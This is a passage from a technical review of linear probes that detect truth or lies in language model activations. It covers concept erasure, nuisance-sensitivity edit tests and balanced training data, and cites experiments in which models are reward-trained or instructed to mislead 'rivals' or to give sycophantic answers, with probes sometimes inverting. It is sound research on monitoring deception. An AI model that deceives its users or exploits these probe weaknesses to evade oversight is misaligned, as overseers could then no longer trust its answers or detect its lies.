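The average score is zero for both tokens, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the average scores of true and false texts differ by 3 when the texts end in "Yes" and by only 1 when they end in "No". With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the AUROC is 0.98 on "Yes" texts and 0.76 on "No" texts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves more generally that LEACE can leave such differences even when target and nuisance are independent. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* also found in experiments that low linear leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within each class.

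An eraser can also leave leakage when the model represents the token differently on new data. Training the eraser on more data of the original kind reduces sampling error but doesn't fix this. Suppose the token shifts activations by (2, 0) on bare questions and by (2, 1) on questions that follow an instruction. An eraser fitted on bare questions deletes only the first coordinate, so a shift of 1 remains in the second when there is an instruction. The token then changes the probe's score by the probe's weight on that coordinate.

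The defence doesn't cover probes with a hidden layer or linear probes with more than two possible verdicts. In the earlier four-point example, suppose a probe chooses the highest of three linear scores of the coordinates x and y: x + y for "true", −(x + y) for "false", and 1 for "unsure". It chooses "true" at (1, 1), "false" at (−1, −1) and "unsure" at the other two points, which are exactly the "No" texts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their experiments, classifiers built to reveal gender needed only four to eight labels to recover it completely from the erased biographies.

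### Changing only the nuisance

The most direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to edit a text so that only the nuisance changes, then see how far the probe's score moves. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, did this for several kinds of probe, though not for truth probes. Two toy scores show why accuracy can't replace the test. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare

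s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1.

Under s₂, every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both s₁ and s₂ therefore rank the examples perfectly and have an AUROC of 1. But changing N alone moves s₂ by α and does not change s₁. At α = 0.9, changing N moves s₂ 90% as far as changing T does.

Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance:

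| Texts | Target | Nuisance | What the edit changed | Edits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | The comments on the food | 86 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Pronouns, gendered nouns and first name | 1,451 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" to "fails" | 834 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" | 736 |

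People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Two language models then compared each pair of texts without being told which was edited, and Klein kept a pair only if both judged that the target was unchanged and the text still read well. This filter removed 59% of the restaurant edits but only 7% of the gender edits. Klein also made placebo edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much scores move when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

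The probes read activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all the tokens in a text. For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 linear probes using three standard methods, seven layers and various training settings. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after an edit to the nuisance, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. It is positive if the score moves towards the class that the new nuisance value usually accompanied in training. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the edit moves the score as far as a change of target class would.

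### Equally accurate, unequally sensitive

The fourth column below gives the range of sensitivities among standard probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The last two columns compare a logistic regression with one that Klein fitted after erasing the nuisance.

| Target, nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Sensitivity of equivalent probes | Logistic regression | After erasure |
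|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 0.25–0.63 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Opinion, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 0.02–0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
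| Opinion, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Opinion, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 0.06–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Among equally accurate occupation probes on Qwen, changing a person's gender moved some probes' scores more than four times as far as others'. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't solve this, because more accurate probes were sometimes less sensitive and sometimes more sensitive. The rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings and models.

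Erasure helped in every row. On Qwen, it cut sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first person, while AUROC fell by 0.001 and 0.002. The remaining shifts are small, since the typical placebo shift ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 across the experiments. Food is the exception, with a sensitivity of 0.34 after erasure, so rewriting the comments on the food still moved Qwen's service score a third of the way to the other class.

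Klein's eraser removes the average nuisance difference within each target class, as TC-LEACE does, so these figures don't show how well ordinary LEACE would work. Klein doesn't explain the remaining sensitivity. One likely cause is that the eraser estimates its directions from only 2,000 texts. Another is that the eraser removes the average difference between biographies of men and women, which also reflects what the biographies are about, while an edit changes only a few words. The deleted direction may therefore differ from the direction in which the edit moves the activation.

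In the two Amazon settings, the probes' sensitivity to a nuisance depended more on its correlation with the target in the training data than on any natural link between the two. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first person is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each nuisance agree with the target in 90% of the training examples, the probes relied on first person at least as much as on negation. When Klein trained on data without that correlation, the net shift for the best probes was within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of Amazon reviews.

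Individual scores could shift even when the net shift was small. For food on Qwen, training without the correlation lowered the typical net sensitivity to 0.07, but the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, was still 0.25. So a probe can be unbiased overall but give an unreliable score for a particular text.

Klein also found that one can choose a less sensitive probe by comparing AUROC on the exceptions to the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. On Qwen, averaged over three training samples, choosing an occupation probe this way instead of by overall AUROC lowered its sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13, or to 0.03 when the candidates included probes fitted after erasure. A high score on the exceptions isn't sufficient evidence of low sensitivity by itself, because a probe that uses only the nuisance,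 with its sign reversed, would also rank them perfectly.

Two other language models reviewed samples of the accepted negation edits. One rated 12% of them as wrong and the other 22%, usually because the opinion or its strength had changed. All the probes were linear and none targeted truth, so the size of these effects can't be carried over to truth probes.

### What the test would require for truth

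Replacing only the answer token can change whether the text is true, so it isn't a nuisance-only edit. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" becomes false if "Yes" is changed to "No". With lettered answers, researchers can swap the order of the options, so that the same answer changes from "A" to "B". With "Yes" and "No", they would have to reverse the question as well, for example by asking whether cats are something other than mammals. That adds a negation, so they would need a second edit that rewords the question to a similar extent without changing the answer token.

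Rewording can weaken the truth signal too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on statements altered with typos, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. On simple true and false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes. AUROC fell as the model assigned the altered statements lower probability, and it also fell on exam questions that the model answered correctly. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset and didn't erase anything, so these results show that truth became harder to decode, not that a fixed probe relied on a nuisance.

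The two effects would look different in an edit test. If an edit weakens the truth signal, true texts tend to score lower and false texts higher, and these changes can cancel in Klein's net measure. If the probe relies on the answer token, changing "No" to "Yes" shifts the scores of true and false texts in the same direction. So researchers should report the shifts for true and false texts separately.

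### Erasure on mixed collections of documents

LEACE's clearest practical benefit is in comparing documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) begins with a common problem in text analysis. Grouping documents by the similarity of their embeddings may put tweets in one group and congressional bills in another, instead of producing groups about immigration or education.

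This happens because the usual similarity measure, the dot product, gives every direction its full weight. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, 1 or −1 for topic and 3 or −3 for source. Two documents on the same topic from different sources have a similarity of 1 − 9 = −8, while two on different topics from the same source have a similarity of −1 + 9 = 8. Deleting the source coordinate changes these values to 1 and −1, which correctly ranks the same-topic pair as more similar.

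Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove the source or language from the embeddings of ten models. They then measured the purity of clusters, which is the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. On a mixture of bills and newspaper articles, purity rose for every model, for example from 0.346 to 0.507 for the small model MiniLM. In another test, they used the German summary of a Swiss court case to find the Italian one, or the reverse. With the best-performing model, the right summary ranked first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% afterwards.

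These improvements are stronger evidence than a fall in a nuisance classifier's accuracy because they are in the results that users care about. Erasers fitted on the bills and newspapers, or on court cases, also left performance on separate retrieval and similarity benchmarks about the same.

A truth probe trained on labels probably gains less from erasure, because training can give an irrelevant direction a low weight. The document-matching results are more relevant to methods such as CCS, which tend to find the strongest direction. Across those tests, improvement correlated at 0.79 with the share of the embeddings' variation that lay along their first principal component, which often tracked the source or language. Erasure also needs nuisance labels with enough examples of each value. It gave no improvement on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a handful.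 Fan and colleagues also report that earlier work on removing language from search embeddings had mixed results.

### When the correction adds noise

Correcting a probe's score can add more uncertainty than the score originally had. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. The probe's task is to separate the suspect questions from a reference set the model has not seen. Any difference in wording between the two sets is a nuisance signal, because the probe can use it to tell them apart without detecting whether the model is familiar with the questions.

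One simple correction is to subtract the accuracy of a classifier that uses only surface features from the probe's accuracy. For a truth probe, that classifier could be the one from Namjoo and colleagues. But in Braun's simulations without contamination, this method's false-alarm rate rose from 3% with 96 surface features to 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier less accurate on the same amount of data, so the method subtracted too little.

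Braun therefore split the reference questions into two groups that differed in their surface features, measured how well a probe separated them at each layer, and subtracted that instead. This worked well in simulations. Braun then tried it on models whose training data contained a known, randomly chosen part of a benchmark. One of four tests appeared to detect contamination, with a p-value of 0.0075, though the result had not been significant without the correction. But the correction depended on how the reference questions were split. Over eight random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the test statistic under chance alone. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

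Braun subtracted a baseline rather than erasing anything, so these figures don't measure the noise in LEACE. But LEACE also relies on averages and covariances estimated from a sample of texts, so a different sample would give a different eraser. Researchers can check how much this matters by fitting the eraser and the probe on several random samples and comparing the probe's scores on the same test texts.

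### A smaller leak, a larger error

Even a precise measurement of leakage may not predict the error it causes, because the two depend on different things. A fresh classifier's AUROC depends on how large the nuisance shift is compared with the noise around it. The change in a linear probe's score depends on the size of the shift and the weight the probe gives it. Suppose that true and false texts differ by 2 along one coordinate, that the token affects another, and that the probe weights the two coordinates equally:

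| Token shift | Noise (standard deviation) | AUROC of a token classifier | Shift as a share of the truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |

The first leak is easy to detect but hardly changes the probe's score. The second moves the average score halfway from false to true, even though detection of it is close to chance.

*Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (Pan, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in particle physics. Pan trained networks to distinguish jets of particles produced by top quarks from background jets. Each network's representation had one part for this task and another for nuisances such as detector conditions. Leakage here is how well a new classifier could identify top-quark jets from the nuisance part, which is the reverse of its meaning for an erased truth probe. Pan then used the networks' scores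 to estimate signal strength in simulated data with detector changes that the statistical analysis did not allow for, and measured the largest error.

Across 18 trained networks, the rank correlation between leakage and this error was 0.036, close to zero. Pan fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the comparison on new data with three random starts. Separating the two parts lowered the leakage AUROC by 0.32 to 0.34 each time and barely changed accuracy on the main task. But the largest error rose from 0.013 to 0.022 in the first run and from 0.005 to 0.015 in the second, and fell from 0.009 to 0.006 in the third. Pan suggests that small changes among the highest-scoring jets can dominate the error, while the leakage measure averages over all jets. The same could happen with a truth probe used to flag only the most suspicious answers, so its errors need measuring among those answers as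 well as over the whole test set.

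## Can better training data separate truth from surface cues?

Researchers can add training examples in which the cue and the truth disagree, instead of erasing the cue from the activations. A probe that relies on the cue then gets some training examples wrong. This can work even when the cue agrees with truth on every original example, a case in which erasure fails. In that case, the average activations for the cue's two values differ in exactly the way that those for true and false texts do, so LEACE deletes all linear information about truth along with the cue, and a linear probe fitted to the result can do no better than guess.

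### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu's secret-bit game, in which a model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite, isolates this problem. If the bit is 1 and the code for the reply is K for 1 and L for 0, the four labels are:

| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

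Each game uses a new pair of letters, randomly assigned to 0 and 1. The prescribed letter therefore varies independently of the prescribed answer, even among allies. Without this code, the model would reply "0" or "1", and the answer token would always match the prescribed answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

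Random letters stop the probe from using a particular letter as a shortcut, but they don't separate the true bit from the prescribed answer. With allies, these two labels are identical, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained with the same algorithm on the same activations will have the same weights. Testing on more allies can't show which of the two labels the probe tracks.

With rivals, the two labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between the probe's two AUROCs. Draw one rival game with a true bit of 1 and another with a true bit of 0, and call the probe's scores s₁ and s₀. Then

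AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

A true bit of 0 means a prescribed answer of 1, so the positive and negative examples trade places when the same scores count as predictions of the prescribed answer:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

The probabilities of the three outcomes (s₁ higher, s₀ higher, or a tie) add up to 1, so the two AUROCs do too. Jayabahu confirmed this to within rounding error at 751 combinations of layer and experimental setup. A truth AUROC of 0.1 on rivals could also be reported as 0.9 for detecting the prescribed answer, and neither figure shows that the model no longer represents the truth.

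### Fitting on both kinds of context

If the training data include rivals labelled with the true bit, a probe that reads the prescribed answer will get those examples wrong. Jayabahu calls this mixed fitting. To test it, he trained models by reinforcement learning to play the game. The original scheme paid 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for misleading a rival, and deducted 1 and 2 points for doing the opposite. Other models only received an instruction to lie to rivals. The AUROCs below are for the true bit, measured at the final layer on rival games that neither probe had seen:

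| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
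| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could still read the true bit, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth. The last two rows come from models that never learned the rival's half of the game and gave every rival the same answer. Their ally-fitted probes mostly ranked the true bit correctly, so a probe can succeed even under perfect aliasing, depending on what the activations happen to contain.

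The earlier calculation for probes trained only on "Alice:" statements also shows how this failure can arise. Let T be 1 or −1 for the true bit and A be 1 or −1 for the prescribed answer, and suppose they shift the activation by tT and pA along two perpendicular directions. A difference-in-means probe fitted on allies, where A = T, then gives rivals, where A = −T, a score of

(t² − p²)T.

If the prescribed answer is twice as strong as the truth, the probe's score for rivals is −3t²T, so it ranks every rival game backwards. When the training data contain equal numbers of allies and rivals, A no longer correlates with T, so the probe gives A no weight and its score is t²T for both allies and rivals.

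The pattern across layers fits this account. In one run with a 42-layer Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe was accurate on rivals in the earlier layers, but fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and to 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Activations near the output may well encode the coming reply more strongly than the fact behind it. In four reward-trained models, the directions of the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probes had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. The similarity would be −1 if the mixed-fitted probe were just the ally-fitted one with its sign reversed.

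Jayabahu's appendices include a small test of erasure on the version of the game without letters. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, so the difference between the vectors for "0" and "1" is the direction that determines which digit the model prefers. Jayabahu deleted this direction and refitted the ally-only probe. The inverted probe on the reward-trained Gemma still had an AUROC of 0.000 on rivals, and the working probe on an instructed Llama went from 0.998 to 0.997. This is weak evidence against token erasure in general, because information about the answer may also lie along other directions. Still, with the same models, changing the training data raised the probe's AUROC from near 0 to 1.

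### How much the game can show

Mixed fitting used 700 games and ally fitting about 350, and Jayabahu didn't repeat the comparison with equal numbers. Too little data would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0, so the smaller sample probably didn't cause the inversion. But we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than a judgement about what is true. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work the bit out. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the rule is that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts swap the quantities or replace "fewer" with "more", so neither which queue is larger nor the wording of the rule predicts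 the bit by itself.

On an instructed Gemma, the mixed-fitted probe for an inferred bit stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could perfectly read both pieces of information needed to infer the bit, so the model seems to combine them later. This is reasonable evidence that the probe isn't reading a token from the prompt. But the model was only 73% accurate with allies in this version, and three attempts to train models on it with rewards failed, so nobody has reproduced the main result with an inferred bit.

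The same task shows how a gap in the training data can produce a wrong probe. When every training prompt used the "more" rule, the bit always matched which queue was larger. From layer 8 onward, the probe was perfect on new prompts with that rule, but on prompts with the opposite rule its AUROC was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

The mixed-fitted direction measured truth better, but it was not better at steering the model's behaviour. Jayabahu added varying amounts of each direction to an instructed Gemma's activations at layer 32 and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The rate ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the mixed-fitted one. When the bit was 0, the mixed-fitted direction produced no truthful answers at any strength.

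### Refitted and frozen probes

Separating the labels matters even more when researchers compare one model under different prompts, or before and after training. They can fit a new probe for each condition or reuse one probe unchanged, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to mislead rivals, ranging from a hint to a demand that it always do so. The weights were the same throughout, and the game had no letter code. He fitted one probe on ally games under a standard wording and kept it frozen, then fitted a new probe on ally games under each of the other 14 wordings. The frozen probe's AUROCs on rival games ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, which suggests that no wording inverted the model's representation of truth, even though the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The largest gap came under the strictest wording,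 where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival games, although both had classified every held-out ally game correctly.

Differences in the model's behaviour don't account for this. Among 12 pairs of wordings that produced nearly the same rate of false answers, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. On the ten of those pairs that the frozen probe could score, its AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025.

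A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu fitted a probe on stated bits, with allies and rivals together, and it scored as low as 0.282 when he applied it to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, while refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both scores, because the frozen score measures whether an old direction still works and the refitted score measures whether any direction does.

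### Adding negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had applied the same remedy to negation two years earlier, in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They traced the failure of truth probes on negated statements to two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true statements from false ones, and a polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but with the sides swapped when the statement contains a negation.

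This has the same form as the secret-bit game, with negated statements in place of rivals, so the same formula applies if t and p are the strengths of the two directions. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity-dependent part.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that learns the two directions from simple labelled statements. A summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that the classifier was 94% accurate on such statements. On 52 scenarios in which the context led LLaMA3-8B to lie, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The abstract on the conference's website gives 82% rather than 95% for the realistic lies, so that figure depends on the version of the work. These results compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the benefit of adding negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann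 had already added negated statements to their training data, on a different model, with little success.

Layer depth may explain part of this inconsistency. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Variance grows with the square of a direction's strength, so the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will be inverted on negated ones at layer 7, useless at layer 12 and accurate in later layers, which matches the results by layer described earlier. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.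 Negated training data are therefore most useful for probes of early layers.

Balancing the training data for one cue doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction represents truth. A reader of the summary suggested that the general direction might combine several features that only coincide with truth in the data so far. Bürger agreed that he couldn't rule this out, though the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

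### Training on many kinds of truth

A broader approach is to train on many different kinds of statement, in the hope that no single cue predicts truth in all of them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that increasing the variety of training data helped more than increasing the amount.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests the limits of this approach, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Its basic datasets cover statements true by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Two other datasets are harder.

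The sycophancy dataset consists of answers that the model changed to please the user. The researchers first asked science and maths questions without any context to get the model's normal answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claims expertise and believes a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. They paired each lie with a case that had the same biography and question, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own.

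The other hard dataset places statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user expects falsehoods, true statements are labeled as lies.

A probe trained on any of the five basic kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two harder datasets. A probe trained on all of the datasets did well on each of them. A common direction may therefore still exist, even though a narrow training set is unlikely to find it. But the joint probe was tested only on kinds of data it had been trained on, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect a kind of lie nobody has collected yet.

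To predict which probes will transfer, the researchers compared the weight vectors w_A and w_B of probes trained on two different datasets, using

r = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The reason for the difference is fairly intuitive, because r equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes already separates true from false there, the other will do so to the extent that its scores agree. But this means that the prediction requires a probe trained on the new domain, and so it requires labels from that domain.

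Probes trained on four of the basic datasets were worse at detecting sycophantic lies after chat training, with an AUROC of 0.74 on Llama-3.3-70B's base model and 0.62 on the chat version. Training data that is broad enough for one version of a model may therefore be too narrow for a later one.

The researchers also used erasure, but to map truth rather than to clean a probe. When they ran iterative nullspace projection on all the datasets together, the first five directions worked across domains, and the first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on lies about insider trading. They then used LEACE to remove the linear truth signal for one basic kind of truth at a time. Probes trained on the other kinds still separated their own statements perfectly but fell to chance on the erased kind. On the remaining kinds, some probes transferred well and others failed completely,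 depending on the pair of training and test kinds. Different kinds of truth therefore share some directions but not others.

If several directions carry truth, erasing a nuisance direction that overlaps with truth need not destroy the truth signal. Jayabahu saw this in Gemma. After he deleted the mixed-fitted direction from its activations, a new probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

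### Instructing the model to answer wrongly

Von Klinski and colleagues provide the clearest evidence so far that adding targeted training data can repair a probe. They started with a probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, presented as the model's turns in a chat. The training data balanced affirmative and negated statements, but the probe still failed, with an AUROC of 0.105 on Llama 3.3 70B, when tested on cases where the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the correct answer breaks it.

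They then added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, they told the model to "always answer with No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted "Yes" as one reply and "No" as the other, and labelled each as correct or incorrect. The wrong reply follows the instruction, and the models gave it over 99% of the probability. A probe that detects obedience or likely text will therefore get these examples wrong.

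The table compares the two probes. The persona columns show how each probe does on correct and incorrect answers that follow the same prompt, which asks the model to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

| Model | Personas, before | Personas, after | Formatting test, before | Formatting test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.035 | 0.988 |
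| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 | 0.044 | 1.000 |

The new probe was also trained on an extra topic, chemical symbols, but a version trained without it did just as well on Llama. The formatting, read-out token and classifier type stayed the same, so the forced wrong answers are very probably what fixed the probe.

This worked even though the cue and truth weren't perfectly balanced. In the other two-thirds of the training examples, the model is asked to state a fact, so a true statement is also the obedient one. The remaining third was enough to tell truth and obedience apart.

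The researchers acknowledge that they built the training data to remove the formatting cue, so the perfect scores on the formatting test are less impressive than they look. The personas are a more independent test, but the correct answers there are again disobedient and improbable. Even with the new data, the probe's AUROC on Gemma 3 fell to 0.693 for one character, a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. On Gemma 4, a different probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", passed all the tests for individual cues with AUROCs of at least 0.99, but scored 0.171 on the personas. Some other cue must have misled it, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it was.

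### Cues outside the training set

Removing words from the text can also expose a cue. *The Illusion of Intent* does this with probes that detect malicious requests, which often score near-perfectly even on datasets they weren't trained on. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Losing that evidence alone would have left AUROC at about 0.5, so the remaining text must have pushed the probe's scores in the wrong direction. The researchers also built a test in which harmless and malicious prompts share the same vocabulary. These probes don't target truth, but the result shows that success on several datasets is poor evidence that a probe has learned a general concept when the datasets share the same predictive words.

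A harder task can limit a probe even when the wording hardly changes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can check the two-city statements by comparing two facts, but it has to count for longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations did poorly on sums with three.

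Prompt wording also affected transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare two-operation sums worked only weakly on simple facts about cities. When the prompt asked the model to judge whether each statement was correct, the same kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.96. Using a question like this in both training and testing may be an easy way to improve a probe, but it didn't help with the harder counting tasks.

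### What separated data cost

Training data can distinguish truth from a cue only through examples in which they disagree. If they agree in a share γ of cases and a researcher needs at least n exceptions, the dataset must contain about

N = n / (1 − γ)

examples. With n = 25, the minimum that Jayabahu used for evaluation, this gives 250 examples at 90% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. At 100% no dataset is large enough, and the researcher has to create exceptions. Fitting a direction in thousands of dimensions can take far more than 25 of them.

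Jayabahu worked out the agreement for lie detectors whose training prompts tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. If the two prompts are equally common, and the model lies at a rate of d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one, then "the prompt asked for a lie" matches "the model lied" in a share

γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. An obedient Gemma never lied under the honest prompt and always lied under the deceptive one, so γ was 1, and the data couldn't show whether a probe detected lies or instructions. Llama lied in 12% and 69% of cases, so γ was about 0.79. A less obedient model is, oddly, the more useful one here.

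The main difficulty is getting labels. Ordinary LEACE requires labels only for the cue, while separated data require truth labels for the exceptions, as task-conditional LEACE does. Truth labels are easy to produce for arithmetic or geography, and they exist for the quirky models because researchers planted those models' errors. But a developer monitoring a model for deception may have no confirmed lies to train on, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

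The number of combinations also grows quickly, and covering every combination of ten two-valued cues takes 1,024 kinds of example. Balancing each cue against truth separately takes far fewer, but combinations of cues can still predict truth. Suppose half of the true statements are long and half contain a negation, and the same holds for the false ones. Neither cue alone predicts truth, yet every true statement could be either long and negated or short and affirmative, and every false one either long and affirmative or short and negated. A probe could then use the combination if the model represents it linearly, as models sometimes do.

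Balancing and erasure both require someone to identify the cue first. Varied data has an advantage over erasure because it can, by accident, break the correlation between truth and some cues that nobody has identified. Even for a known cue, Klein's decorrelated training removed most of the average bias but left some individual scores unstable.

Researchers also have to decide what the labels mean. When a model is prompted to play a dishonest character and says something false, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels the statement honest because the user expects it, while von Klinski and colleagues label it a lie because the model's default persona would reject it. A probe that fits one set of labels perfectly must get such statements wrong under the other, however carefully each dataset balances its cues.
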